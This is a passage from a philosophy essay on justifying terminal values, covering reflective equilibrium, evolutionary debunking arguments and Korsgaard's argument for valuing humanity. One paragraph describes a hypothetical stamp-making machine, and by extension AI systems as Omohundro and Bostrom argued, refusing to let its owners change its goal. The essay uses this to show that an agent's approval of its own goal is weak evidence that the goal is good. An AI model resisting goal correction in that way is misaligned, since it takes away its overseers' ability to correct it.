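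Defenders of wide equilibrium treat such findings as background theories. If Peter Singer is right that we object to pushing someone off a footbridge to save five others mainly because our ancestors evolved to recoil from close-range violence, we can discount that judgement and keep the rest. Beisbart and Brun generalise this by leaving the question of which intuitions are trustworthy to specific theories of each source of belief. They think a theory of justification should not decide this, just as it should not decide how well people see in the dark. Tersman (2018) argues in *Recent Work on Reflective Equilibrium and Method in Ethics* that nothing in the debate about evolution decisively strengthens the case against the method. That may be correct, because arguments of this kind threaten every way of knowing about value, including Sidgwick's and Moore's. But Brandt asked whether moral judgements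 have any credibility, and showing that other methods face the same problem does not answer him.

Daniels replied to Brandt that ethics is at an earlier stage than science. We trust observation reports because we have a good theory of how perception works, and we developed that theory only by relying on observation reports. He added that we might one day have a comparable theory of moral judgement. The comparison is fair but limited, because we can already say roughly how a burglary leads to a witness's report, while philosophers do not agree even in outline on how the badness of pain could lead anyone to judge that it is bad. Constructivists propose that the standpoint of people who value things fixes the facts about value, which would explain why our considered judgements tend to be right. This lets those judgements count as evidence, but it gives up the idea that value is independent of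 those who judge it.

Finnur Dellsén defines reflective equilibrium in terms of probabilities. A person is in equilibrium if her degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability and everything she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory that they confirm most strongly. This definition clearly explains why she should judge theories as wholes and not piece by piece. But Dellsén takes her degrees of confidence as given, and Brandt doubted that these deserve any trust. Making the method more precise does not settle whether they do.

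### A monstrous starting point

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), illustrate Brandt's worry by imagining someone who believes that people are morally required to kill at random occasionally. He holds this view calmly and confidently, has his facts right, and does not stand to gain from it, so it passes Rawls's tests for a considered judgement. He then adjusts his principles and his other judgements until they agree with it and with one another. If equilibrium is sufficient for justification, he is justified in believing that he ought to kill at random.

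This case is unlikely but possible. A man who considered every moral theory and argument would come under great pressure to abandon such an odd belief, and in the formal model far fewer positions survive the process than enter it. But the killer can keep his judgement as long as he is more confident of it than of anything that conflicts with it, and the method lets Nora keep hers on the same condition.

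The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a killer whose beliefs support random killing with a scientist whose unshakeable belief in creationism spoils her results, although she appears to follow scientific procedure. We do not conclude from her case that science is flawed. The comparison suits a defender who claims only that making beliefs cohere usually helps, but it is less suitable for one who thinks justification consists in coherence, because we criticise the creationist by citing fossils and radiometric dates, which are relevant whether or not she accepts them. If there is comparable evidence against random killing, its force does not depend on what coheres with the killer's beliefs.

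Kelly and McGrath recommend that only judgements that are already reasonable should enter the process of reflective equilibrium. Most defenders of the method reject this restriction because they think one cannot decide which judgements are reasonable before considering the relevant theories. Without the restriction, however, they have no way to exclude at the start someone whose initial judgements endorse killing. Accepting it is a particular problem for coherentists, because they must then grant that some moral judgements are reasonable before any equilibrium supports them, which is essentially what foundationalists claim.

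Requiring starting judgements to have some credibility of their own, as Beisbart and Brun do, is probably the best response. It concedes Brandt's main point, but the requirement is much weaker than Sidgwick's or Moore's because no judgement has to be certain or self-evident. Many slightly credible judgements could together strongly support a terminal value. The killer's judgement presumably has no such credibility. But telling him so means relying on a theory about which moral judgements are credible, and Nora would test that theory against judgements about dogs, fish and betrayed husbands that the killer may not share.

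## Testing values with the values one already has

Nora and the killer each examine their values using values they already hold, and each approves of the result. The woman who checks her memory by recalling how often it was right does something similar. She learns something from this check because she might have remembered many mistakes. Likewise, the worth of Nora's approval depends on how easily she could have disapproved.

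### Principles that satisfy themselves

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1981), in *Why is there something rather than nothing?*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Explanations*, considered principles that apply to themselves. A principle is *self-subsuming* if it has the very feature that, according to the principle, makes principles true or acceptable:

1. Every principle with feature C is true.
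2. This principle has feature C.
3. So this principle is true.

*Values and Beliefs* (Weismuller, 2012) gives Kant's categorical imperative as an example of a principle that passes its own test. The imperative tells people to act only on principles that everyone could act on, and everyone could act on the imperative itself.

This is worthless as a proof, because its first premise is the principle itself. Nozick knew this, but suggested that *if* such a principle is true, its own content might explain why. When we explain values by deeper values, we eventually run out of deeper ones. The deepest value then seems either to have no explanation or to be explained by facts that are not values, which would mean deriving an "ought" from an "is". A principle that explained itself would avoid both outcomes.

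Many philosophers think that nothing can explain itself. *Self-Explanation and Empty-Base Explanation* sets out a simple argument for this view. If one fact explains another, the second holds because the first does, but no fact holds because it itself holds. The article then develops a notion of self-explanation that is meant to escape the argument. Even if it succeeds, the grounding problem remains, since explaining why a principle is true does not help someone who doubts that the principle is true.

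"Every sentence with seven words is true" has seven words, so it passes its own test. It also implies that the moon is made of green cheese, since "The moon is made of green cheese" has seven words too. "Every sentence with exactly eight words is true" passes its own test as well, and it implies that the moon is *not* made of green cheese.

Principles about value can conflict in the same way. Suppose a king's subjects hold that they should accept whatever principles he commands them to accept. If he commands them to accept that principle, it becomes self-subsuming. A neighbouring queen can do the same with her own subjects, then order them to despise everything the king's subjects admire.

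Some principles fail their own test. For example, "Accept only principles that make people happier when they accept them" fails if people who live by it worry so much about happiness that they become miserable. By its own standard, they should then reject it. Self-subsumption can therefore rule out principles that defeat themselves, but it can't determine which of the rest to accept.

"It is valuable that there be values" passes the test easily. If it is true, there is at least one value, and by that principle it is good that there is one. Weismuller discusses a thought experiment from later in Nozick's book that illustrates this. An all-powerful being is alone and can choose whether there will be any values. Before the choice, no standard makes either option better. If the being chooses values, then in Nozick's words "the values created validate their own creation", because by those values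 it is good that they exist and it was good to create them.

But if the being had made suffering the only good, creating values would still have been a good choice by the new standard, provided it led to enough suffering. And if the being had created no values, there would be no standard by which that was a mistake. The experiment gives no reason to prefer a world of pleasure to a world of suffering, or either of them to a world without value.

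Weismuller argues against nihilism using a related principle, that we are directly justified in valuing the justification of values. The principle satisfies itself because it is a justification of that kind. He admits that it is trivial, in that no other truths about value follow from it.

### Loops of reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, discusses the same kind of circularity in reasoning about facts. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he begins by asking why he believes that the sun will rise tomorrow. It has risen on thousands of days, but this supports his belief only if the future will resemble the past, and people usually justify that assumption by saying that it always has.

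He imagines minds that reason the opposite way and think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing. When someone asks why they keep reasoning this way, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their rule, a long record of failure is a good reason to expect success, so the rule also meets its own standard.

Yudkowsky accepts that he has to use his mind to decide how far to trust it, but denies that this makes all circular justifications equally good. Suppose a sheet of paper says that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If believing the sheet were a way to learn the mass of helium, one could learn physics without observing anything. We have no plausible account of how the writing could have come to depend on the atom's mass. Natural selection, however, can explain how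 brains came to be fairly good at prediction, because it would have eliminated those that were hopeless at it.

He also distinguishes between refusing to examine an assumption and continuing to examine it with the best reasoning one has, even if that reasoning depends on the assumption. He points out that people who lose their religion are still believers when they notice that nobody answers their prayers, or that the story of creation makes little sense even on its own terms.

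Yudkowsky admits that someone who wants to defend circular reasoning can claim to be reflecting. He expects a person determined to reason in a circle to call a scrap of paper reading "Trust me" a reflective loop, but he thinks we should be able to tell reflection from circular reasoning "by common sense".

His examples suggest a better criterion than common sense, namely that a rule should fail its own test when it predicts badly. The sheet of paper could not fail its own test whatever happened. Our habit of learning from experience could, because if nature became irregular, we would learn from experience to rely on the habit less. But being able to fail is not enough. Minds with the opposite habit would lose confidence in it if it kept working, because they would expect the run of success to end, and they would gain confidence in it if it kept failing.

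A useful self-test therefore needs a real possibility of failing, and failure has to be likelier if the thing tested is mistaken. The likelihood ratio from the calculation about witnesses can measure this:

L = P(passing | reliable) / P(passing | unreliable).

Suppose a reliable memory would pass the woman's check 95 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one 40 per cent of the time. L, the ratio of the two, is about 2.4. If she was 50 per cent confident in her memory beforehand, passing should make her about 70 per cent confident. The sheet of paper passes whether or not it is accurate, so L is 1 and what is written on it about itself is no evidence that it is accurate.

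Tests with a high L are much harder to find for values. Unlike "the sun will rise tomorrow," "pain is bad in itself" makes no prediction that could turn out to be false. The nearest thing to a failed prediction is probably disappointment. A man may pursue fame for twenty years, become famous and find that he does not care. He will count this against fame if he thinks good things satisfy the people who get them. But someone whose duty bores her need not conclude that duty is worthless, because she may never have thought its value lay in satisfying her.

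In *Normativity*, the AI researcher abramdemski (2020) applies Yudkowsky's loop to values while discussing how machines could learn what people value. He thinks that facts about what people would choose and how their brains' reward systems work settle only what people do value. For what people *should* value, he finds no ground truth, only a process of revision that can revise any particular thing, including what makes a revision legitimate. A commenter objects that if the process can revise everything, only physics limits where it ends up. The author replies that the process may still need some fixed structure, as a programmable computer does, but that this structure can assume very little.

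The reply leaves a problem for anyone who wants to justify a terminal value. If the fixed structure assumes very little, a hedonist and a lover of honour could both use it to revise their values for years and still disagree. If it assumes enough to make them agree, they can ask why they should trust those assumptions.

### Goals that approve of themselves

A goal can also pass its own test for a reason that has nothing to do with its merits. Suppose a machine's only goal is to produce stamps, and its owners offer to give it the goal of producing coins instead. The machine judges the offer by how many stamps will result. If it keeps its goal it will make 1,000 stamps, and if it accepts the new one it will make none, so it refuses. A machine that wants only coins would refuse the opposite offer. In general, if U measures success by an agent's present goal and V by some other goal, then usually

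E[U | keep U] ≥ E[U | adopt V],

where E is the expected result, because an agent that still has U will go on choosing whatever it expects to do best by U.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this point about AI systems in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. They expected an AI system to resist changes to its final goal, almost whatever that goal was. Both allowed for exceptions. The stamp machine, for instance, should accept the new goal if a trustworthy buyer offers it 5,000 stamps for doing so. But these exceptions depend on bargains and side effects, not on whether the original goal was good. L is therefore close to 1, and a system's approval of its own goal is almost no evidence that the goal is good.

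Unlike the stamp machine, people value more than one thing. A vain woman may wish she were not vain because she notices that her vanity makes her dishonest and that her friends find it tiresome. Her vanity fails the test because she also values honesty and friendship. If she cared only about being admired, she might decide to hide her vanity better, but she would have no reason to want to lose it.

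### The Darwinian dilemma

Yudkowsky considers the worry that most minds satisfied with themselves would be wrong, and answers that natural selection produced ours, not chance. This is a reasonable answer for beliefs about tigers, because people who are wrong about tigers get eaten. For values, the American philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses natural selection to argue in the other direction. Her target is normative realism, which she takes to hold that some truths about value do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. The argument runs as follows:

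1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. A realist must say either that this influence has no relation to the truths about value or that it has one.
3. If it has none, most of our value judgements are probably false.
4. If it has one, natural selection must have favoured our ancestors for grasping the truths about value, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
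5. So realism can't give a satisfactory account of where our values came from.

Street supports the first premise with judgements common in all times and cultures. People think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. A creature that thought the opposite would run off cliffs and attack its offspring, and would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel moved to protect their young and return favours. Street claims that we inherit basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than our considered judgements, and that these tendencies strongly influence what we go on to judge. She calls the evolutionary details speculative and argues that her conclusion follows if they are roughly right.

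A realist who sees no relation between natural selection and the truths about value must treat any match between our values and those truths as an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares this position to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist may answer that people have also spent thousands of years reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But reflection tests some value judgements by others, as reflective equilibrium does, so if selection distorted all our value judgements, it distorted the ones we test with. She compares this to cleaning contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

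Street thinks the realist's more plausible option is to say that natural selection and the truths about value are related. The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that selection favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured giraffes for their long necks. Street calls this the *tracking account*. She contrasts it with the *adaptive link account*, on which value judgements helped our ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses. For example, the thought that one good turn deserves another leads people to return favours, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Both help survival, and we can explain why without supposing that the thought is true. Street finds the adaptive link account simpler, clearer and more informative.

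Some realists contest this part of the argument. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. But realists also need to explain how the truth of a value judgement could have affected survival. False beliefs about where tigers are are obviously dangerous, whereas a parent who feeds her children helps them just as much whether or not she really has a duty to do so.

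Street finds it far-fetched that our values are mostly wrong, and takes this as a reason to reject realism in favour of views such as constructivism, which do not need a coincidence for our values to be right.

### Assuming that survival is good

*The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (David Enoch, 2010) offers realists an explanation of how our judgements about value could agree with the truths about value, although neither produced the other. Two students may similarly give the same strange exam answer because they read the same book. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favours creatures that survive, and it has made us value things that help us do so. Our judgements will then tend to agree with the truths about value. Philosophers call this a *third-factor* reply, because a third thing, the goodness of survival, connects the judgements and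 the truths.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Knut Olav Skarsaune uses pleasure and pain instead. Selection made our ancestors enjoy food, sex, social standing and their children's welfare, and people tend to value what they enjoy. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then many things selection led us to value are good because we enjoy them. Selection could produce this match between our values and what is good by making certain things pleasant, without tracking any truth about value.

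Street anticipated a reply of this kind. She asks whether a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is unreflectively inclined to stop it. If not, we could have enjoyed pain and sought it out, which she thinks absurd. If so, the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude, and realism as she defines it is false. Skarsaune answers that she conflates disliking a sensation, being moved to stop it, and judging it bad. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel hold that pain is bad whatever we *judge* about it, and they never denied that it involves dislike. He seems to be right, but this makes his realism weaker than the kind Street set out to refute.

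It is harder to justify the realist's assumption that pleasure or survival is good. Skarsaune tries to avoid the assumption by considering both possibilities. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, selection has pushed us towards the truth in the part of life where its influence is strongest. If not, many or most of our value judgements are false anyway, such as that we have a reason to take an aspirin for a headache or not to hit ourselves with a hammer. Realism implies that we would be badly wrong in that case, but Skarsaune sees no objection to realism here, because we would in fact be wrong.

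This is a good defence of realism against the charge that it leads to scepticism whatever is true about value. But it does not show which of the two possibilities is actual, so it does not justify the belief that pain is bad. Skarsaune also has to grant that selection may have misled us about other things, such as how to treat outsiders, though he thinks that its influence there is weaker and that people often resist it.

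Enoch's version assumes that survival is good, and Street calls such assumptions "trivially question-begging". In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, the philosopher Katia Vavova compares them to the reply of a patient whose optometrist suspects he is colour-blind. The patient points to a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue to him, so his colour vision must be fine.

A species with different values could make the same third-factor reply. Darwin speculated that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If their philosophers learned about natural selection and began to doubt their values, they could assume that the survival of the hive is good, note that selection had made them value whatever helps the hive, and conclude that their judgements are largely correct. Our ability to make this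 reply is therefore no evidence that our values are better than theirs.

### Setting every value aside

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova agrees that there is something suspicious about the third-factor reply, but thinks that banning it ruins Street's argument too. Vavova distinguishes two principles that someone might use to argue from selection's influence on our value judgements to the conclusion that we should abandon them. The first requires us to give up a belief if we have no good reason to think it true, and the second if we have good reason to think it *mistaken*. In both cases, a good reason must not depend on the beliefs in question.

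If we could keep only the beliefs we had independent reason to think true, we would have to give up almost all of them. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside every belief that came from the senses, we would have no way to judge whether the senses are reliable. We would also have to give up the theory of evolution, which depends on observation. Someone who demands this kind of justification for values is therefore raising a general sceptical problem, and natural selection is irrelevant to it.

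To give us evidence that we are *mistaken*, Street's argument needs the premise that true moral beliefs differ from adaptive ones. Selection favoured true beliefs about cliffs and tables. We think it favoured some false moral beliefs because we judge them by the moral beliefs we already have. For example, suspicion of people who look different may once have helped our ancestors, but we think it wrong to treat people worse because of their race. If we have to set all our moral beliefs aside, then for all we know morality requires exactly what selection favours, and selection would have led us to the truth.

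Vavova concludes that the argument fails whether or not we may rely on some of our moral beliefs. If we may, we can start from the belief that pain is bad and correct the others. If we may not, we have no way to judge whether we are mistaken. She adds that a more ambitious version, directed at our beliefs about what we have reason to believe, undermines itself because it must itself be a reason to believe something.

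A person can know that a method is unreliable without knowing the right answer. Vavova considers someone who tries to find out who the nineteenth US president was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. Even if he knows nothing about American politics, he can know that he has about a 2 per cent chance of being right, because he knows that drawing a name has no connection with who was president. To make the same calculation for morality, we would have to know that selection has no connection with moral truth, and Vavova argues that we can't establish this without moral assumptions.

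Vavova acknowledges that her argument does not vindicate our moral beliefs. It removes one reason for thinking them mistaken but gives none for thinking them correct. This is a serious limitation for the grounding problem, because Hume's man was asked why he hated pain and could give no reason, though nobody had claimed he was wrong to hate it. Vavova treats the request for a reason as an ordinary sceptical demand, which nobody could meet for perception either.

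The comparison with perception only partly helps someone who tests his values with the values he already has. It shows that he is not irrational just because he can't defend all his values from outside them. But people who rely on their senses keep finding out that they were wrong. When someone trips on a step he didn't see, the fall forces most people to conclude that the step was there, whatever they believed before. Few experiences correct a value in a way that people accept regardless of what else they value.

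### Using some values to test others

People can still learn something by holding some values fixed and using them to test others. A nineteenth-century officer, for example, might wonder whether honour is worth dying for. If he judges honour by his ideas about courage and shame, it will almost certainly pass, because he learned those ideas from the people who taught him to duel. Honour is more likely to fail if he thinks about his friends, or about a widow he met after a duel over a card game. He cared about friendship and grief before he cared about honour, and he cannot know in advance what he will conclude from them.

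Honour might fail when a man tests it against his other values. He might find that he wants to be brave and truthful, and that he valued duels only because he thought they were the only way to show these qualities. If honour passes, he has some reason to think better of it than before, because his concern for his friends could have counted against it but did not. The strength of that reason depends on whether he is right to value friendship, and on whether friendship would have been more likely to count against honour if honour were worthless.

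## Korsgaard's argument from valuing anything to valuing humanity

The officer could give up honour because he valued friendship, and he could give up friendship if something else mattered more to him. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that as long as he values anything, he can't give up valuing what Kant called humanity, our capacity to decide by reasoning which ends to pursue. If she is right, we don't have to pick a terminal value from the many things people care about, because caring about any of them commits us to this one.

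### "Why should I care?"

Korsgaard offers her argument as an alternative to normative realism. Suppose morality requires a man to die rather than betray his friends, and he asks whether he really has to. A realist answers that he does, because it is a fact that he ought to. This answer helps if the man is unsure what morality requires. But if he knows what it requires and doubts that it has any authority over him, the realist has only repeated the claim he doubts. Korsgaard adds that realists believe in such facts because they are already confident that people have obligations, so they can't use the facts to restore someone else's confidence.

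Tanyi (2017), in *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons*, distinguishes two readings of Korsgaard's question to the realist, "Why should I care about these facts?" On the first, someone knows what he ought to do but feels no inclination to do it. This reading does realists little harm, because they have many ways of explaining how moral judgements move people. On the second, he feels the inclination, perhaps because of his upbringing, but sees no reason to act on it. Tanyi thinks the question is most serious on this second reading, which Korsgaard also adopts in her later work.

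Her main example is the principle that we have a reason to take the means to our ends. Suppose a woman wants to catch a train and asks why she should apply this principle. A realist might say that one of her ends is to take the means to her ends, and that applying the principle is a means to that. But this gives her a reason only if the principle already holds. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, uses a similar example from logic. George accepts "if A then B" and accepts A, but does not see that B follows. Giving him the rule of inference as another premise doesn't help, because he would need to use the rule to get from the longer list to B.

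The realist can reply that anyone who asks this question is asking for a reason and has just been given one. In an example that Korsgaard borrows from Scanlon, a driver will hit a pedestrian unless he turns the wheel. That is his reason to turn it. If he asks why he should care about this reason, he can ask the same about anything else we offer. Korsgaard's own theory would not satisfy him either, since he can ask why he should care what his values commit him to.

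Peter Railton tries to stop the questioning before it starts. People often trust their eyes and their desires without making a judgement, and he thinks this default trust is justification enough. Tanyi answers that such trust depends on standing judgements about what counts as a reason, and that people can question these judgements too, even if they rarely do.

I think the realist's reply succeeds against anyone who demands a reason for heeding reasons in general. It is weaker against someone who doubts that a particular consideration is a reason, because "it just is one" gives them no grounds for accepting that it is. Korsgaard hopes to do better by starting from something the doubter already accepts.

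### The search for conditions

Korsgaard first published her argument in 1986, as a reading of Kant's principle that we must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Kahn (2023), in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Rational agents have to see their ends as objectively good.
2. Nothing is objectively good independently of rational beings.
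3. If (1) and (2) are true, rational agents have to see their capacity for rational choice as unconditionally good.
4. If they have to see it that way, they should always treat humanity as an end in itself.
5. So they should always treat humanity as an end in itself.

Korsgaard calls a thing objectively good if it is good unconditionally, or if it is good on some condition that is met. The third premise depends on a search for such conditions, which Kahn illustrates with a piece of chocolate. A man who decides to eat the chocolate takes eating it to be good. It is good only if he wants it, but wanting it is not enough, since a man with gout may want red meat that will make him ill. So the chocolate must also contribute to his happiness. Following Kant, Korsgaard thinks that his happiness is good only if he deserves it, and that he deserves it only if he has a good will. A good will needs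 no further condition, so the search ends there. She regards a good will as the capacity for rational choice, perfectly exercised. By choosing the chocolate, the man presupposes that this capacity is good unconditionally. He doesn't value it as the capacity of a chocolate-lover, so consistency requires him to value it in everyone.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argues for the same conclusion through *practical identities*, the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as friend, nurse or Catholic. *Valuing humanity* notes that the exact form of her argument is not entirely clear, but an example shows how it works. A cellist gets up early on Sunday to practise, though she would rather sleep. Unlike an animal that follows its strongest impulse, she can ask whether either impulse gives her a reason to act. She decides to practise because she belongs to a quartet.

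Korsgaard argues that being a cellist gives someone reasons to act only if she sees some value in it. She could sell the cello and live as a gardener or a Buddhist, but without any such identity she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. She needs one because she is human, and humans step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them. If being a cellist matters because humans need something to live by, then it must also matter that humans get what they need. The cellist can replace her other identities but cannot stop being human. Korsgaard concludes that she must value her own humanity if she is to act for reasons at all.

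### Whether our ends have to seem good

Korsgaard defends the first premise by saying that when we act, we take ourselves to be following reason, and reason directs us to objectively good ends. Some philosophers think we only have to see *something* good in an end, so we can knowingly choose the lesser of two goods. Others think we don't have to see anything good in it. As Kahn points out, the premise implies that people who say they don't care that their ends are bad must be confused or lying. The man who buys cigarettes he no longer enjoys seems to be neither. Korsgaard could reply that a craving moves him and that he doesn't really choose to buy them. That is plausible for cigarettes, but then the premise applies only to choices a person endorses.

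Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, objects that Korsgaard's definition of "objectively good" is too weak. If strawberry ice cream is good on condition that Langton likes it, and she does like it, the definition makes it objectively good. Most people would call its goodness subjective. We can easily agree that we see our ends as objectively good in this weak sense without thinking that they matter to anyone else.

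Elsewhere, Korsgaard explains absolute goodness both as what everyone would judge good, whatever their standpoint, and as what everyone could join in pursuing. Kahn doubts that these are equivalent, and recalls Kant's joke about King Francis I, who said he wanted just what his brother Charles wanted, namely Milan. Both senses are strong enough to make my ends matter to other people, but I doubt that the man with the chocolate thinks his eating it matters to everyone.

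The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has a similar doubt. He hopes that others won't interfere with his projects, but he doesn't think they have a reason to help him just because they can see that his projects make sense for him. Kahn replies that Godfrey-Smith may have overlooked what follows from how he sees his ends, just as someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without seeing all their consequences. That is possible, but Korsgaard would still have to show that her conclusion follows.

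### Whether the source of value has value

The second premise excludes realism. Korsgaard defends it by saying that even if things were good independently of us, we would have no way to detect it. Kahn says that the argument fails without this premise, and *The Value of Humanity* finds that the argument relies heavily on her other arguments against realism. The cellist may say that she practises because the music is beautiful, or because the other players are counting on her, and never mention her need for an identity. If the beauty of the music is a reason in itself, the questions stop before they reach her humanity. So Korsgaard can't use the argument to refute realists. At most, she can use it to show people who have already given up realism that they have to value humanity.

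Even those people could stop the search earlier. A hedonist would stop at happiness, which she thinks is good whether or not anyone deserves it. Others would accept that a good will is unconditionally good but deny that the mere capacity for choice is. Kahn notes that perfect things of a kind do not generally have the same value as ordinary ones.

A more general objection is that whatever gives other things their value need not have value itself. Langton observes that war can produce good poets and chicken manure can produce good roses. She compares Korsgaard's agents to gods who congratulate themselves on being good because their love makes other things good. She admits that it would be hasty to reject the argument on these grounds alone. Manure brings good roses into existence, but it is not what makes them good, and Allen Wood has warned against confusing the two. He adds that if we treat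 someone's recommendations as authoritative, we must respect that person's authority. But Wood thinks this authority doesn't depend on our respect for it, and Langton notes that Korsgaard, who rejects realism, can't easily say the same about value.

Korsgaard has since given a different answer, which doesn't rely on the general claim that a condition of value must be valuable. She says we normally show that we value people by treating the things they want or need as worth caring about. A father who values his daughter cares whether she gets to her swimming lesson, even if swimming bores him. The man with the chocolate treats himself the same way when he acts on his liking for it simply because the liking is his. So he values himself, even if he has never thought about it.

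I find this more convincing than the search for conditions, because it appeals to what valuing a person involves and needs no principle about where value comes from. But it shows only that the man values himself as someone with likes and interests, and he may not care about his capacity for rational choice.

### A woman who valued nothing

In her early essays, Korsgaard held that human beings simply have unconditional value. She later thought that we confer value even on ourselves. Langton adapts Socrates's question in Plato's *Euthyphro* and asks whether we value human beings because they have value, or they have value because we value them. When an umpire calls "Out!", he reports something that was already true, but when a boss shouts it at an employee, she makes it true by saying it. On Korsgaard's later view, we similarly make ourselves valuable by valuing ourselves.

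Langton tests this view with the case of Maria von Herbert, a young student of Kant's work who wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended. In a second letter she told him that nothing attracted her and that she found herself almost superfluous. She took her own life in 1803. If people have value only because they value themselves, Maria had none. Korsgaard accepts something close to this. When people end their lives because they feel worthless and think nothing has value, she finds it hard to say they have done wrong, since they have "violated no value" they still believe in. Langton takes this to show how far Korsgaard has moved from Kant, who thought nobody can lose their dignity, whatever they think of themselves.

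Korsgaard may have a partial answer. If anyone who values anything must value humanity wherever it occurs, Kant had to value Maria when he read her letters, whatever she thought of herself. But her value would still depend on someone valuing something. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan, 2025) reconstructs the argument in light of criticisms by Langton, Paul Guyer and Andrea Sangiovanni.

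### Humanity or animal nature

If the man with the chocolate values himself as someone with likes and interests, he values himself for something that dogs have too. Korsgaard welcomes this implication. She argues that some of the interests we treat as important, such as avoiding suffering, are ones we have simply because we are animals. In treating them as important, we value the self for whom things can be good or bad, and a dog is also such a self. She concludes that consistency requires us to treat all sentient beings as ends in themselves.

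This would also give Hume's man a reason for hating pain. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard says that pain is painful mostly because we have an urge to fight certain sensations, which is why lying down can help even though the sensations stay the same. An animal in pain perceives a threat to itself and revolts against it. Pain is then the perception of a reason rather than a reason itself, just as hunger is how an animal perceives that it needs to eat. So the man could say that he hates pain because he values the creature under threat. This explanation fits a burnt hand better than a migraine, which may pose no threat but still seems worth stopping.

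Kahn argues that the extension to animals fails, because people may value their animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being. Korsgaard replies that nobody could sincerely say this. She thinks anyone about to lose their reason for good would care whether they were tortured afterwards. Kahn is less sure. When he asks his students whether they should fear torture after their memories have been wiped, most say no. Even if people do care, that may not be because they value animals as such, since many people care what happens to their own corpses without valuing corpses in general.

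The students' answers are only modest evidence, since losing one's memory differs from losing one's reason. Kahn's stronger objection is that the extension undermines the original argument. The search for conditions was supposed to show that the power of rational choice is the condition of all goodness. If so, a person's animal interests are good only because a rational being chooses to satisfy them, and it is natural to value them only as the interests of a rational being.

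One could instead conclude that the search for conditions may have ended in the wrong place, because red meat is bad for the man with gout before he makes any choice about it. Korsgaard (2025) points in this direction in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, where she holds that all value came into existence with life. The search could therefore end at happiness, a good will, the capacity to choose or sentient life, and deciding between them would take some further argument.

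### From my humanity to yours

Even if the man with the chocolate has to value his own humanity, he might care nothing for his neighbour's. An egoist will say that he values his capacity to choose because it is *his*. He can agree that his neighbour has just as much reason to value hers, and conclude that they should each look after themselves. Similarly, two chess players each understand why the other wants to win, but neither sees this as a reason to lose.

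In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone can't answer the egoist. She argues instead that reasons can't be private, modelling this on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language only one person could understand. If you call a stranger's name in the street, he can't carry on as before. He has to stop or ignore you, and if he ignores you, he will probably feel that he owes you an excuse. If he is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him, he realises that he would resent it and think the other person had an obligation to stop. He would think so simply because he is a person, and since you are a person too, he has the same obligation to you.

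Korsgaard is right that people seem to need a reason to ignore a cry for help more than they need one to answer it. But a tormentor can understand every word you say and conclude only that *you* have a reason to want him to stop. If reasons are like the words of a language, other people must be able to understand yours, but it doesn't follow that they have to act on them. Resentment is better evidence for Korsgaard, because it is hard to resent an injury without thinking that the other person had a reason not to inflict it. Her argument might persuade anyone who resents being hurt, which is nearly everyone, but an egoist who merely disliked being hurt would not be inconsistent.

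Korsgaard makes this step harder when she says that we give weight to our interests only because they are ours. If the man counts his own interests for that reason, he has no similar reason to count his neighbour's.

### A value that no valuer could reject

If every step worked, Korsgaard would have an answer to Nero, whom Hume could condemn only by appealing to feelings that Nero did not share. She could tell him that by treating revenge as worth pursuing, he had committed himself to valuing human beings, including his mother. He could still have her killed, but that would conflict with what his own choice presupposed. The argument could start from any value he had, so nobody would first have to show that the value was good.

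Even if everyone who values anything must regard humanity as valuable, they might all be wrong. A man may be unable to walk across a frozen lake without trusting the ice, and the ice may still break. Korsgaard rejects this comparison because she explains value in terms of valuing, so she does not think there is an independent fact about value that all valuers could have missed. Street also explains value in this way, but denies that every valuer must end up valuing humanity.

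Korsgaard also has little to say to Maria, because her argument has to start from something Maria values. Korsgaard could point out that Maria wrote letters and asked for help, so she must have thought that getting an answer would be good. Constitutivists make a similar point about everyone who acts. But if it was inconsistent for Maria to want an answer while thinking herself worthless, she could have resolved this either by valuing herself or by no longer wanting the answer, and consistency alone would not have given her a reason to choose one over the other.

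## Values derived from what it is to act

Constitutivists try to derive norms from action alone. They think that acting has a built-in aim, which everyone who acts must share, and that this aim gives people reasons. Even Maria von Herbert, whom nothing attracted, would share it, because she was acting when she wrote to Kant. If constitutivists are right, at least one terminal value may need no support from other values, because nobody can act without pursuing it.

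### The comparison with chess

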